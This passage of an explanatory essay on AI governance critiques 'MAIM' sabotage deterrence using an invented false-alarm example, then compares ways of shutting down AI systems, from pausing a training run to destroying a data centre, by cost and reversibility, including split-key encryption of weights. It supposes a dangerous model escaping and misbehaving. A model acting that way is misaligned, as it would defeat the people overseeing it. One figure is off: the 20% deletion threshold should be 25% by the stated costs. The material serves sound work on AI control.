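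The idea's great strength is that it needs very little trust. A state can threaten sabotage without a treaty, and according to the paper, the major powers are already in this position because AI projects are so easy to damage. The early steps also do limited harm, since a company that loses a week of training can go back to an earlier copy of the model.

But an important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear state retaliates after explosions that everybody can detect, whereas under MAIM a state has to attack because of what it thinks a rival's computers are about to produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that a spy agency recognises 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, it flags 40 real bids and 95 ordinary projects. If its government attacks every flagged project,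 about 70% of the attacks hit ordinary projects.

Each state also decides alone whether to sabotage, so the most alarmed government decides for everyone, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to hide or scatter its data centres, or to speed up its work. One proposal is to build data centres far from cities and agree on which actions would count as escalation. Both measures would make mistaken sabotage less deadly, but states would still have no better evidence for deciding when to act.

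A government that can inspect a rival's training runs has less need to guess what the rival is doing, and the fear of sabotage might persuade states to accept inspectors. The off switch and MAIM could therefore work together, although a state might worry that inspectors would reveal targets to saboteurs.

### Pausing a run, deleting a model, disabling a data centre

"Shutting down" an AI system can refer to actions that vary widely in how easy they are to undo. The rules in the last column are rough judgements.

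| Action | Undoing it after a mistake | Who should be able to order it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | Restart from the last saved copy | One researcher or a monitor |
| Withdraw a released model | Switch it back on, after customers have lost some work | A duty team, with a quick review |
| Delete every copy of the weights | Train the model again, perhaps for months | Most of a group of holders, after a delay |
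| Cut power to a data centre | Restore power and repair any damage | The operator, or a government with a legal order |
| Destroy a data centre | Rebuild over years, with no remedy for deaths | Almost nobody |

Suppose a dangerous model would do $4 billion of harm if it escaped, and either pausing or deleting it would prevent this. If a needless pause costs $1 million, pausing is justified under the earlier rule for stopping once the chance of escape is above 0.025%. If needless deletion costs $1 billion in retraining, deletion is justified only above 20%. Even above 20%, there is no reason to delete the model if pausing it would be enough.

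Deletion makes more sense when a pause can't remove the danger, for instance if thieves are about to copy the weights, but it is useless once they have copied them. Deletion also destroys evidence that investigators may need to work out why the model misbehaved, which is another good reason for the Kill Switch bill's rule about preserving weights.

A company can avoid most of this choice by encrypting the weights beforehand and splitting the key among, for example, nine holders, any five of whom can recover it. In an emergency, one person could wipe the working copies and leave only the encrypted one. If the alarm turned out to be false, five holders could restore the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption and approval by several people among its protections for unreleased weights, though as a defence against theft.

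Cutting the power is less targeted because a data centre may also run payment systems or store hospital records. A government that wants this option should require operators to be able to switch off the AI chips separately, and should test that they can. Bombing the building would also stop those other services and could kill staff. It might not stop the AI project if the company keeps a copy of the model elsewhere.
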